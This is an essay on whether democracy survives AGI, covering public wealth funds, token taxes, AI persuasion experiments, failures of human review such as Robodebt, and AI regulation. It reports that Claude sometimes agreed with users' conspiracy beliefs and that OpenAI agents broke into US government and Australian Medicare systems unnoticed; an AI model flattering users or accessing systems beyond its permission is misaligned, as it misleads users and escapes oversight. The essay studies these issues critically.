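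Dictatorships also vary in how they treat people they do not need to tax. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers share more when they fear revolt, as several Gulf monarchs did. Drago and Laine warn that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear.

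The comparison with oil supports building strong institutions before the money arrives, but it can't show how likely they are to survive AGI. Norway has shared its oil windfall, but its government gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and its economy, army and civil service still depend on Norwegians. No country has yet tested whether a democracy will keep sharing wealth once it no longer depends on its people.

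### Making a share hard to take away

A public wealth fund like Norway's would give citizens part of the income from capital without a new vote on taxes every year. In the imaginary country, a fund that owned 16% of all capital would earn the 45 needed to restore workers' old income. The fund would be cheaper to build before investors became convinced that AGI was coming, because share prices would rise once they were. But politicians would control the fund, and they could spend it before an election or use it to favour certain companies. A government that needed its citizens less could also cut the payments.

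Giving each citizen shares would spread that control. Davidson points out that people would still own capital after losing their wages, but this reassures only those who have some, and in Britain the households with the highest incomes hold most of the wealth. He proposes giving everyone capital and letting them spend only the returns, which would extend that reassurance to everybody else. A government could still confiscate the shares, though taking them from millions of named owners would be more conspicuous than trimming a budget.

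The best time to spread ownership is while workers still have bargaining power. Most people can save only from their wages, and investors need those savings until the economy reaches what Edhan and Hellman call "breakaway", when the income from machines and AI is enough to pay for further automation. In their model, investors may start to reduce their reliance on workers' savings even earlier, while the savings are still useful to them.

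Taxes can raise money from capital that neither citizens nor the state owns. The simplest method is to raise existing taxes on profits, but companies can move profits abroad. Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots in 2017, but governments would have to decide what counts as a robot and whether it has replaced a worker.

*Position* proposes taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to each dollar a customer spent on them. The companies that rent out computing power would check how many tokens an AI developer had sold. If they could not count the tokens from outside, they would charge a rate based on average use, and if that failed too, they would inspect the system.

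A token tax would be easier to enforce than a robot tax, but it might miss most of the wealth. The proposal exempts AI that businesses buy to produce something else, to avoid discouraging investment. If AGI designed a car and ran the factory that built it, the tokens it used would be exempt. The tax would also be hard to collect from people who run downloaded models on their own computers, a problem the paper leaves for further research. A token tax could supplement a tax on capital income or a general sales tax, but it is unlikely to replace either.

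Several sources of income would be safer than one. A citizen with some shares, a payment from a public fund and a benefit tied to national income would not lose everything if a government abolished one of them. But a government that had stopped answering to voters could abolish all of them in turn, so these measures cannot replace political rights. They work best by keeping citizens rich enough to defend those rights.

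### Countries with no vote

Even if one country's control of AGI were perfectly democratic, its citizens could share the wealth fairly among themselves and leave the rest of the world poor, because people abroad would have no vote. Korinek notes that national governments have ways to compensate people who lose from economic change, but no institution redistributes on a large scale between countries. Countries that depend on cheap labour to attract factories could lose their main advantage just as they needed help.

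Foreign ownership makes even national redistribution harder. If foreigners own 80% of the capital in the earlier example of a country whose output has tripled, its residents receive only 57 of the 285 in capital income. A government that can tax only its residents' income has to take 79% of the 57 to raise 45. If it can tax all the capital income earned inside its borders, 16% is still enough. Bastani and colleagues find a similar problem in Europe. When foreign investors supply all the additional capital, automation worsens government budgets even if public services do not grow.

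AI companies could avoid a tax on income earned inside the country. Carvalho describes a company that puts its regional headquarters in a tax haven and has it charge the local branches for using the company's software, so little profit appears where the customers are. A token tax would be harder to avoid this way, because governments would collect it where people use the AI, wherever its owner is based. That makes it more useful to a country that imports AI than to one that exports it.

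A government that imposed such a tax would still depend on the foreign company to supply AGI. Once a country's hospitals and banks relied on AGI, its owner could threaten to withdraw it, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. He expects the United States to gain this power even over rich allies if they rely on American AI as they now partly rely on American defence. Poor countries would have little to bargain with except resources such as rare minerals. He therefore recommends that countries develop their own AI systems.

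Citizens could keep a share of the wealth much more easily if AGI turned out to be cheap. Carvalho thinks this became more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that needed less computing power than many people had expected. If any country could run its own AGI, it could tax the owners at home and ignore threats from abroad. Even a freely downloadable model that was somewhat worse than the best would limit what a foreign supplier could demand. But anyone could also misuse such a model, so a rich democracy might restrict these models to protect its citizens, which could leave poorer countries more dependent on it.

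## Do people still decide when AI advises and administers?

Citizens who keep their vote, their safety and a share of the wealth might still stop running their own affairs. In *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville predicted that democratic nations would have less to fear from tyrants than from guardians. He imagined a government that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would keep citizens safe, supply their needs, manage their main concerns and cover society with small, complicated rules, until people rarely had to decide anything for themselves.

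Tocqueville thought this could happen under an elected government. Citizens would leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master and then return to it. He much preferred an elected guardian to an unelected one, but he worried that people who obeyed in small matters every day would lose the habit of judging and eventually vote badly.

The strong form of this prediction has not come true. Modern states provide far more than any government did in 1840, yet many of their citizens still argue with officials and vote governments out. But these states need ordinary people to staff offices, sit on juries and inspect schools, and AGI could end that need.

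### A guardian that nobody elects

Ruxandra Teslo describes a more extreme version in *Handing over humanity* (2026). An engineer at a large AI company told her he expected a superintelligence to rule everyone permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option and thought it much better than extinction. Supporters of "handover" want people to give control of their future to a superintelligence once they are satisfied that it is benevolent. As Teslo reads him, the essayist Scott Alexander favours a version in which people ask the AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

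Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Later generations would have no chance to choose differently. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she also argues that people who gave up oversight could not know whether the system still served them.

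Nobody has reliably measured how many AI researchers want to hand control to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. He says the only alternative he knows of that is not at least as bad is not building superintelligence.

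The public seems to dislike the idea of AI making major decisions. In a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, reported in Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026), 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

People can let someone else make a decision without losing control of it. They keep agency over the decision if they can understand it, choose between real alternatives and reverse it. For example, a couple who let an accountant handle their taxes keep agency if they can follow her explanation, pick another plan and hire someone else next year. Letting well-aligned AI make most decisions, as Davidson suggests, can also preserve agency, but a permanent handover cannot, because people could not reverse it however good the AI's decisions were.

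### When people let a chatbot decide

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other organisations, is the largest study of how AI affects individual agency. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used AI to classify the conversations so that they did not have to read private messages. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, replace their own moral judgements with the AI's, or act against their own values.

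Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Some users said conspirators were watching them, and Claude agreed. Others asked what to write to a partner, sent Claude's words unchanged and later regretted it, with complaints such as "it wasn't me".

Moderate or severe cases were much more common when the subject was personal. They made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture, but less than 1% of those about software. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations daily.

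These figures mostly measure risk, because a single conversation seldom shows what the user did next. Only 0.048% of conversations contained clear signs that the user had acted on a false belief, though misled users would not always come back to say so. The study also provides little evidence about whether people could manage without AI, since it counts the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values.

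Users gave the risky conversations better ratings than average, so developers who train AI to please its users may make this problem worse. The ratings also limit what we can conclude from the Blue Rose poll, because people who want humans to make the major decisions may still enjoy having a machine make their own decisions.

### Persuasion in experiments and in daily life

Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is part of having agency. The danger is that whoever controls an AI system could use bad arguments to persuade millions of people.

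AI can persuade people who agree to talk with it about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

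The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. With extra training, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so limiting access to the biggest models would not prevent this kind of influence.

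AI can also persuade people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that short conversations with AI made British adults 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so a campaign could use AI to mobilise its own side without changing many minds.

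Researchers paid the participants in all these experiments. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) describes another experiment, in which an AI tried to persuade more than 2,300 Americans to support Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the results may not carry over to real politics.

A field experiment published in November 2026 suggests that people often do not decide when AI advises and administers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.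 Another group used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| Type of persuasion | Change in opinion (standard deviations) | Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Hidden persuasion had little effect, largely because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, but 40% still never saw it mentioned.

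This is reassuring about ordinary voters, who seldom discuss policy with a chatbot, but less so about a government run with AGI, whose ministers and advisers would ask it about policy every day. They would be more like the people who had the open conversation, though they might not know the AI was trying to persuade them. A one-point shift could also decide a close election, though the estimate is too uncertain to show that hidden persuasion would move even that many votes.

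### A human reviewer who misses the errors

Governments often promise that a person will check automated decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefits office makes 1,000 automated decisions a day, a human reviewer signs each one, and 1% are wrong before review. If the reviewers catch two of the ten daily errors, eight people a day still get a wrong decision, or about 2,000 in a working year.

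Even if the reviewers are conscientious, four of them working eight-hour days would have less than two minutes per file. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99% of the time, so the office could not identify bad reviewers by their overall accuracy.

A more accurate system would help, even if it made the reviewers less alert. If 0.1% of decisions were wrong and reviewers caught only a tenth of the errors, fewer than one person a day would get a wrong decision. Human review is therefore a poor reason to trust an inaccurate system. An accurate one may be worth having even when review adds little, but the people it wronged would still need a way to get their decisions changed.

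Skilled people can miss errors too. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made some suggestions wrong on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often AI misleads doctors in practice.

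Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. He argues that these policies can make things worse, because a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look safe. He wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use it. The benefits office could do this by planting files it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers find.

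### Robodebt

Two elected governments harmed large numbers of their citizens with automation far simpler than AGI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, piloted in 2015 and run on a large scale from 2016, was meant to recover benefits from people who had earned more than they reported.

The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight. For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose her job and then claim benefits. The system would average her A$26,000 over the whole year and treat her as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed. She would then get a bill for money she did not owe, unless she could find payslips that might be several years old. Officials used to check many of these cases with employers, but under the scheme people had to gather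 the evidence themselves.

The rule itself was wrong, so a better reviewer at the end of the process would have made little difference. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, the decision stayed unpublished, and the scheme continued.

Journalists, campaigners and legal aid lawyers kept publicizing cases. In November 2019, after Deanna Amato sued, the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful. A few days earlier, it had stopped raising debts based only on averaging. By then it had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It later agreed to refunds and compensation.

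After a change of government in 2022, a royal commission investigated Robodebt. Its 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more childcare benefit than was fair, and some families lost their homes. Parents who could not prove they had paid their own small share of the childcare cost often had to repay the whole benefit. In a hypothetical case, a mother who received €10,000 towards an €11,000 bill, and could account for only part of the other €1,000, might owe the full €10,000.

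People wrote the harsh repayment rule, but from 2013 an algorithm helped choose whom to investigate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the algorithm gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but had to decide on them without knowing why the system had flagged them.

The national ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of about 230 families in August 2017. Reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and a few members of parliament then uncovered much more. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing repayments for years, and changed its interpretation of the law only in October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the next month. Families were still waiting for compensation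 years later.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Automated system in wide use | 2016 | 2013 |
| First official finding against it | March 2017 | August 2017 |
| Decisive court action | November 2019 | October 2019 |
| Inquiry reports | July 2023 | December 2020 |

Both countries therefore took more than two years to get from an official finding to a decisive change in court. Elections were a weaker check than one might hope. Australia's governing coalition won in 2019 while Robodebt was running, and the Dutch prime minister's party came first again two months after the government resigned over the scandal.

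Tocqueville trusted courts and a free press to protect individuals more than he trusted political assemblies. But he noted that courts act only when someone brings them a case, a limit that mattered in Australia. He also defended legal formalities because they slow the powerful down and give everyone else "time to look about". In Australia, checking a payslip with an employer was one such formality.

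The Dutch scandal may have made officials more careful. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands in which people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, members of the public were more willing to accept advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. The researchers did not find this among 1,345 civil servants tested soon after the scandal, and suggest that the publicity had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

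AGI could make mistakes like Robodebt's either harder or easier to correct. Simple arithmetic was enough to show what was wrong with Robodebt's averaging, but errors in an AGI's reasoning may be harder to show. However, a claimant with her own AGI would have legal help whenever she needed it, which most of Robodebt's victims lacked.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Compensation cannot undo the deaths caused by a military mistake. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

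Sources disagree about the cause. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

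Even if a person approved every target, that would not show how carefully anyone checked. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, although separate teams can work at the same time. An investigator would need to know how long the people who approved the school as a target had to look at it, what they saw and whether they could have said no. Nine months later, the public still did not know, and the families of the dead, unlike Amato, could not get an answer by suing.

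### What voters learn at work

Automation may also affect how well voters can judge policies, if voters rely on what they learn at work. *The Division of Understanding* gives the example of a port. A customs officer knows about inspections and a crane operator knows about unloading ships, but a coordinator has to know how inspections, ships and trains affect one another. When the government proposes to expand the port, the coordinator is better able to judge the plan.

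Suppose, with invented figures, that coordinators judge such plans correctly 80% of the time and specialists 50% of the time. If 20 of every 100 workers are coordinators, average accuracy is 56%. If AI takes over specialised tasks and the number of coordinators rises to 40, average accuracy rises to 62%. If AI takes over coordination instead and only 5 coordinators remain, it falls to 51.5%. When accuracy falls, politicians in the model put less effort into designing good policies, because fewer voters would notice the difference.

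Companies have no reason to prevent this, because they pay for knowledge that helps them produce things, and one company's staffing has almost no effect on an election. In the model, even a small saving can lead companies to automate coordination when society would be better off if they automated specialised work.

Giving extra votes to people who understand policy might produce better-designed policies, but it would not necessarily help overall, because politicians would also direct more public money to those people. For the same reason, well-informed groups may prefer to keep others uninformed.

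Some evidence links jobs to political knowledge. In a Dutch survey, workers answered questions about family policy more accurately when their occupational knowledge matched the subject, though this does not prove that their jobs taught them the answers. The model also leaves open what would happen if few people had jobs. Citizens might then learn about government by taking part in it, as Tocqueville hoped they would through local councils and voluntary associations.

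### AI that helps people deliberate

AI could make it easier for people to take part in democratic decisions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues tested a Google DeepMind system that reads group members' opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age, and drafts a statement they might all accept. The members criticise the draft, and the system revises it. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

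The system's advantage over a human mediator is modest, but a city could afford to run it for thousands of groups at once. Participants kept much of their agency because they supplied the opinions and could reject the draft. Citizens would lose some of that agency if officials used the system to guess their opinions without asking them.

AI can also help people who disagree listen to each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle and colleagues had 1,574 Americans discuss gun control online. Some of them received optional suggestions from an AI assistant for phrasing their messages more courteously. These conversations went better, but the participants' views on guns did not shift. The same kind of technology moved opinions by 12 points in another experiment because the researchers gave it a different task.

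Other uses are still mostly proposals. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which one chapter suggests that AI could translate official language into plain words and help people turn everyday experience into arguments that officials recognise. Both could have helped the student with the Robodebt letter. Another chapter draws on the Swiss city of Aarau and on Polish cities, where fairer voting methods for choosing local projects left more voters with a winning project they supported. Most of the improvement came from the voting rule, which other cities can adopt without AGI.

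A prize essay published by the Cosmos Institute argues that AI would fulfil Tocqueville's fear if it let one logic administer everything, but could help people govern themselves if it supported many different associations. This is a reason to prefer several AI advisers to one. If every party, union and newspaper asked the same system for advice, they might disagree less than their members do.

### How to tell whether agency is rising or falling

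A government that used AI widely could test whether people still understood, chose and could reverse its decisions.

| What to measure | Sign that agency is falling |
|---|---|
| Whether officials can explain a sample of decisions without AI | Fewer can give the real reason |
| How many planted errors reviewers catch | The share drops as they use the system longer |
| How often people who challenge a wrong decision win, and how long it takes | Fewer win, or they wait longer |
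| Whether an office can run for a week without AI | It cannot keep up with urgent cases |
| How well citizens can predict what a new policy will do | Scores fall even among people who use AI to follow politics |

Some easier measurements, such as how often staff reject the AI's recommendations, would mislead. Staff who reject 2% of recommendations at random will catch only about 2% of the errors. Planting known errors and counting how many reviewers find avoids this problem, but a precise estimate requires many planted errors. If reviewers found 10 of 50, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Finding 100 of 500 would narrow that range to between 17% and 24%.

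Satisfaction is also a poor guide, since Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that put their agency at risk. A low number of appeals can mean that decisions are good or that people have given up on appealing. An auditor could find out which by re-examining a random sample of cases in which nobody complained. If someone had checked 1% of Robodebt's early demands against payslips, the flaw in its income averaging would have been obvious within weeks.

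## Can elected institutions act in time and restrain those in power?

An audit like that helps only if a government wants to know the answer and acts on it quickly. The best evidence that elected governments do act in time comes from research on famine.

### Why democracies rarely have famines

The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. India is his main example. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed about three million people. After independence in 1947, India had several severe droughts but no famine of comparable scale. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million people, and the government kept the policies that caused it in place for three years.

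In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen attributes democracies' better record on famine to incentives and information. Rulers do not starve in a famine, but elected ones can lose office over it. A free press tells them where people are going hungry. In China, which had no free press, local officials exaggerated their harvests, and at the height of the famine the leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it really had. Famine is also fairly cheap to prevent. It seldom affects more than a tenth of the population, and a government can usually stop it by giving those people money or paid work. During a drought in Maharashtra in 1973, public works employed about five million people.

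Critics such as Olivier Rubin point to Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people went hungry under elected governments and some died. The death tolls are uncertain but far smaller than those of the great famines. Sen's rule that democracies do not have substantial famines therefore holds if "substantial" means very large, but elections do not guarantee a prompt response.

Sen himself found a bigger limit in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), written with Jean Drèze. They compared ordinary death rates and estimated that India had 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's rate. Everyday deprivation in India therefore killed about as many extra people every eight years as the Chinese famine had. Indian voters and newspapers, who would not have tolerated a famine, tolerated these deaths because undernourished children die one at a time and their deaths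 do not make the news.

The Bengal famine of 1943 also illustrates why the people at risk need a vote. The British war cabinet, which controlled the shipping that could have brought more food, answered to a democratic parliament that Bengalis did not elect.

### Which AGI dangers resemble a famine

Sudden mass unemployment would be much like a famine. Millions of voters would notice it within weeks, and governments already know how to send people money. Gradual disempowerment is more like chronic undernourishment, since it happens without any single newsworthy event. An engineered pandemic or a seizure of power would be highly visible, but voters might be unable to undo either.

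Voters also reward disaster relief more than prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares disaster spending in US counties with presidential votes between 1988 and 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent money on relief but not where it had spent on preparedness, even though the paper estimates that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. This suggests that politicians would gain few votes by preventing an AI disaster.

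Democracies sometimes act on a danger that few voters can see. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The 13-year delay between warning and treaty was not catastrophic because the damage built up slowly and the ozone layer could recover, but harm from AGI may be fast and irreversible.

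Governments also depend on AI companies for information about AI, much as Beijing depended on local officials for its harvest figures. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, describes several intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026. Some agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI did not notice these intrusions until researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them. In June another agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox. Independent researchers did the job that Sen gives to a free press, but governments still went weeks or months without knowing that an AI had entered their systems.

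### How far AI advances while a law is in progress

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

The EU's AI Act took nearly 40 months to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. At METR's latest pace, time horizons would double about 11 times in that period, growing roughly 2,000-fold.

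The EU AI Act's rules take effect in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine those developers in August 2026. Most rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and decisions about benefits, were originally due in August 2026 too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

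AI progressed more slowly while the EU was debating the Act than it does now. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. The table applies both rates to the Act's timetable.

| From the proposal in April 2021 to | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Doublings at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force, August 2024 | 39 | 11 | 6 |
| Power to fine developers of general-purpose models, August 2026 | 63 | 18 | 10 |
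| Most rules on high-risk uses, December 2027 | 79 | 22 | 12 |

Six doublings multiply the time horizon by 64, which is far less than 2,000 but still a large change for one law to cover.

The legislators were more adaptable than they appear from counting doublings. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the final Act has a chapter on such models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it lets the Commission change that threshold without a new law. Many legal rules also keep working as technology improves. For example, a rule that makes developers pay for harm they could have foreseen applies equally to models with one-hour and hundred-hour time horizons.

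Doubling a time horizon also does not double what AI can do in practice, or the danger it poses. Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that AI went from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each step multiplies the horizon by ten. The growth rate of these horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

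METR's latest tests also found slower progress on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI does at work. He estimates that the best models in September should have been able to complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes there. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less about its internal work.

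The speed problem would remain even if AI progress were slower than METR estimates. If the useful ability of AI doubled only once a year, it would still grow about tenfold in the time the AI Act took to become law.

Legislators can move much faster after a shock. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania, and 12 days later Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles. They already knew which weapons to ban and had a police force to collect them. For AI, a government would need its standards and inspectors ready before the shock. Kornbluh describes a plan by the US senator Mark Kelly that would give expert agencies six months, or less than two doublings at METR's pace, to publish safety standards.

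### What the public wants and what Washington does

A government may also be slow because its leaders do not want to act. In a poll that AP-NORC published on October 8, 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

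Federal policy has mostly gone the other way. On September 29 President Trump met the heads of leading technology companies at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with them. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026). The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, assign staff to prevent their models from breaking into other systems, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee review the results.

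Trump called the safety accord between the White House and major AI developers "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Görgen adds that the auditors' reports go to the companies' own boards and not to any public authority. If an auditor found a dangerous flaw and the board ignored it, voters might never hear of it. The accord therefore gives leaders neither of the two things that Sen credits with preventing famine in democracies, information about the danger and an incentive to act on it.

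The accord may lead to something stronger, since its text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law, and Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start". By the end of November, Kornbluh could list several new proposals in Congress, including a ban on AI that improves itself, a required off switch for the most powerful models, and independent testing of models before release. These are still only proposals. The federal centre that tests AI has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends about 210 times as much on overseeing drugs.

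Polls and policy can differ without any failure of democracy. Americans voted in 2024 on prices, immigration and many other issues besides AI, and people who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast may care more about their rent. Trump has also argued that China would overtake a country that slowed down, and some voters agree. The gap between polls and policy is more worrying if it persists after voters have made AI a central issue in an election.

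### Whose preferences become policy

The best-known evidence that ordinary Americans have little influence on policy comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated the views of people with middle incomes and of people richer than 90% of Americans, and recorded which side the main interest groups took.

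Gilens and Page found that middle-income people had almost no influence on policy after accounting for the views of the rich and interest groups, although policy appeared to follow middle-income views before that adjustment. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when about 20% of affluent people supported it, and 45% of the time when about 80% did.

Other political scientists have disputed this result. Middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell which of them the government is following. Omar Bashir (2015) showed with simulations that the method could badly underestimate the influence of the middle. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that when majorities of the two groups disagreed, on 185 proposals, the rich got their way only 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Peter Enns (2015) pointed out that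 even if the middle has no influence of its own, it gets most of the policies it wants because the rich want them too.

Gilens and Page argue that citizens who get their way only when richer people agree with them are lucky rather than powerful. Today, people who live mainly on wages and those who live mainly on investments may both want a growing economy. If AGI left the first group living on benefits and the second owning the machines, they would disagree more often about taxes and how fast to automate. Those disagreements would show how much influence middle-income citizens have on policy.

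Their data also show that even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time, a less disputed finding that matters more for speed. This happens because American institutions make it easier to block a law than to pass one. Blocking a law keeps things as they are on most issues, but on AI it lets companies keep changing things without one. The obstacles that would slow a would-be dictator therefore also protect developers from a majority that wants them to slow down.

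The figures are more than two decades old and cover people with high incomes, not just the few executives who met Trump in September. They make it plausible, but do not prove, that those executives have more influence than the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested who may restrain a government's use of AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

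Both sides appealed to democracy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that it would be undemocratic for a company to add its own restrictions to the laws Congress had passed, because voters had elected the president and Congress but not Anthropic. Amodei argued in a public statement that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought using AI this way on a mass scale was incompatible with democratic values, and that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

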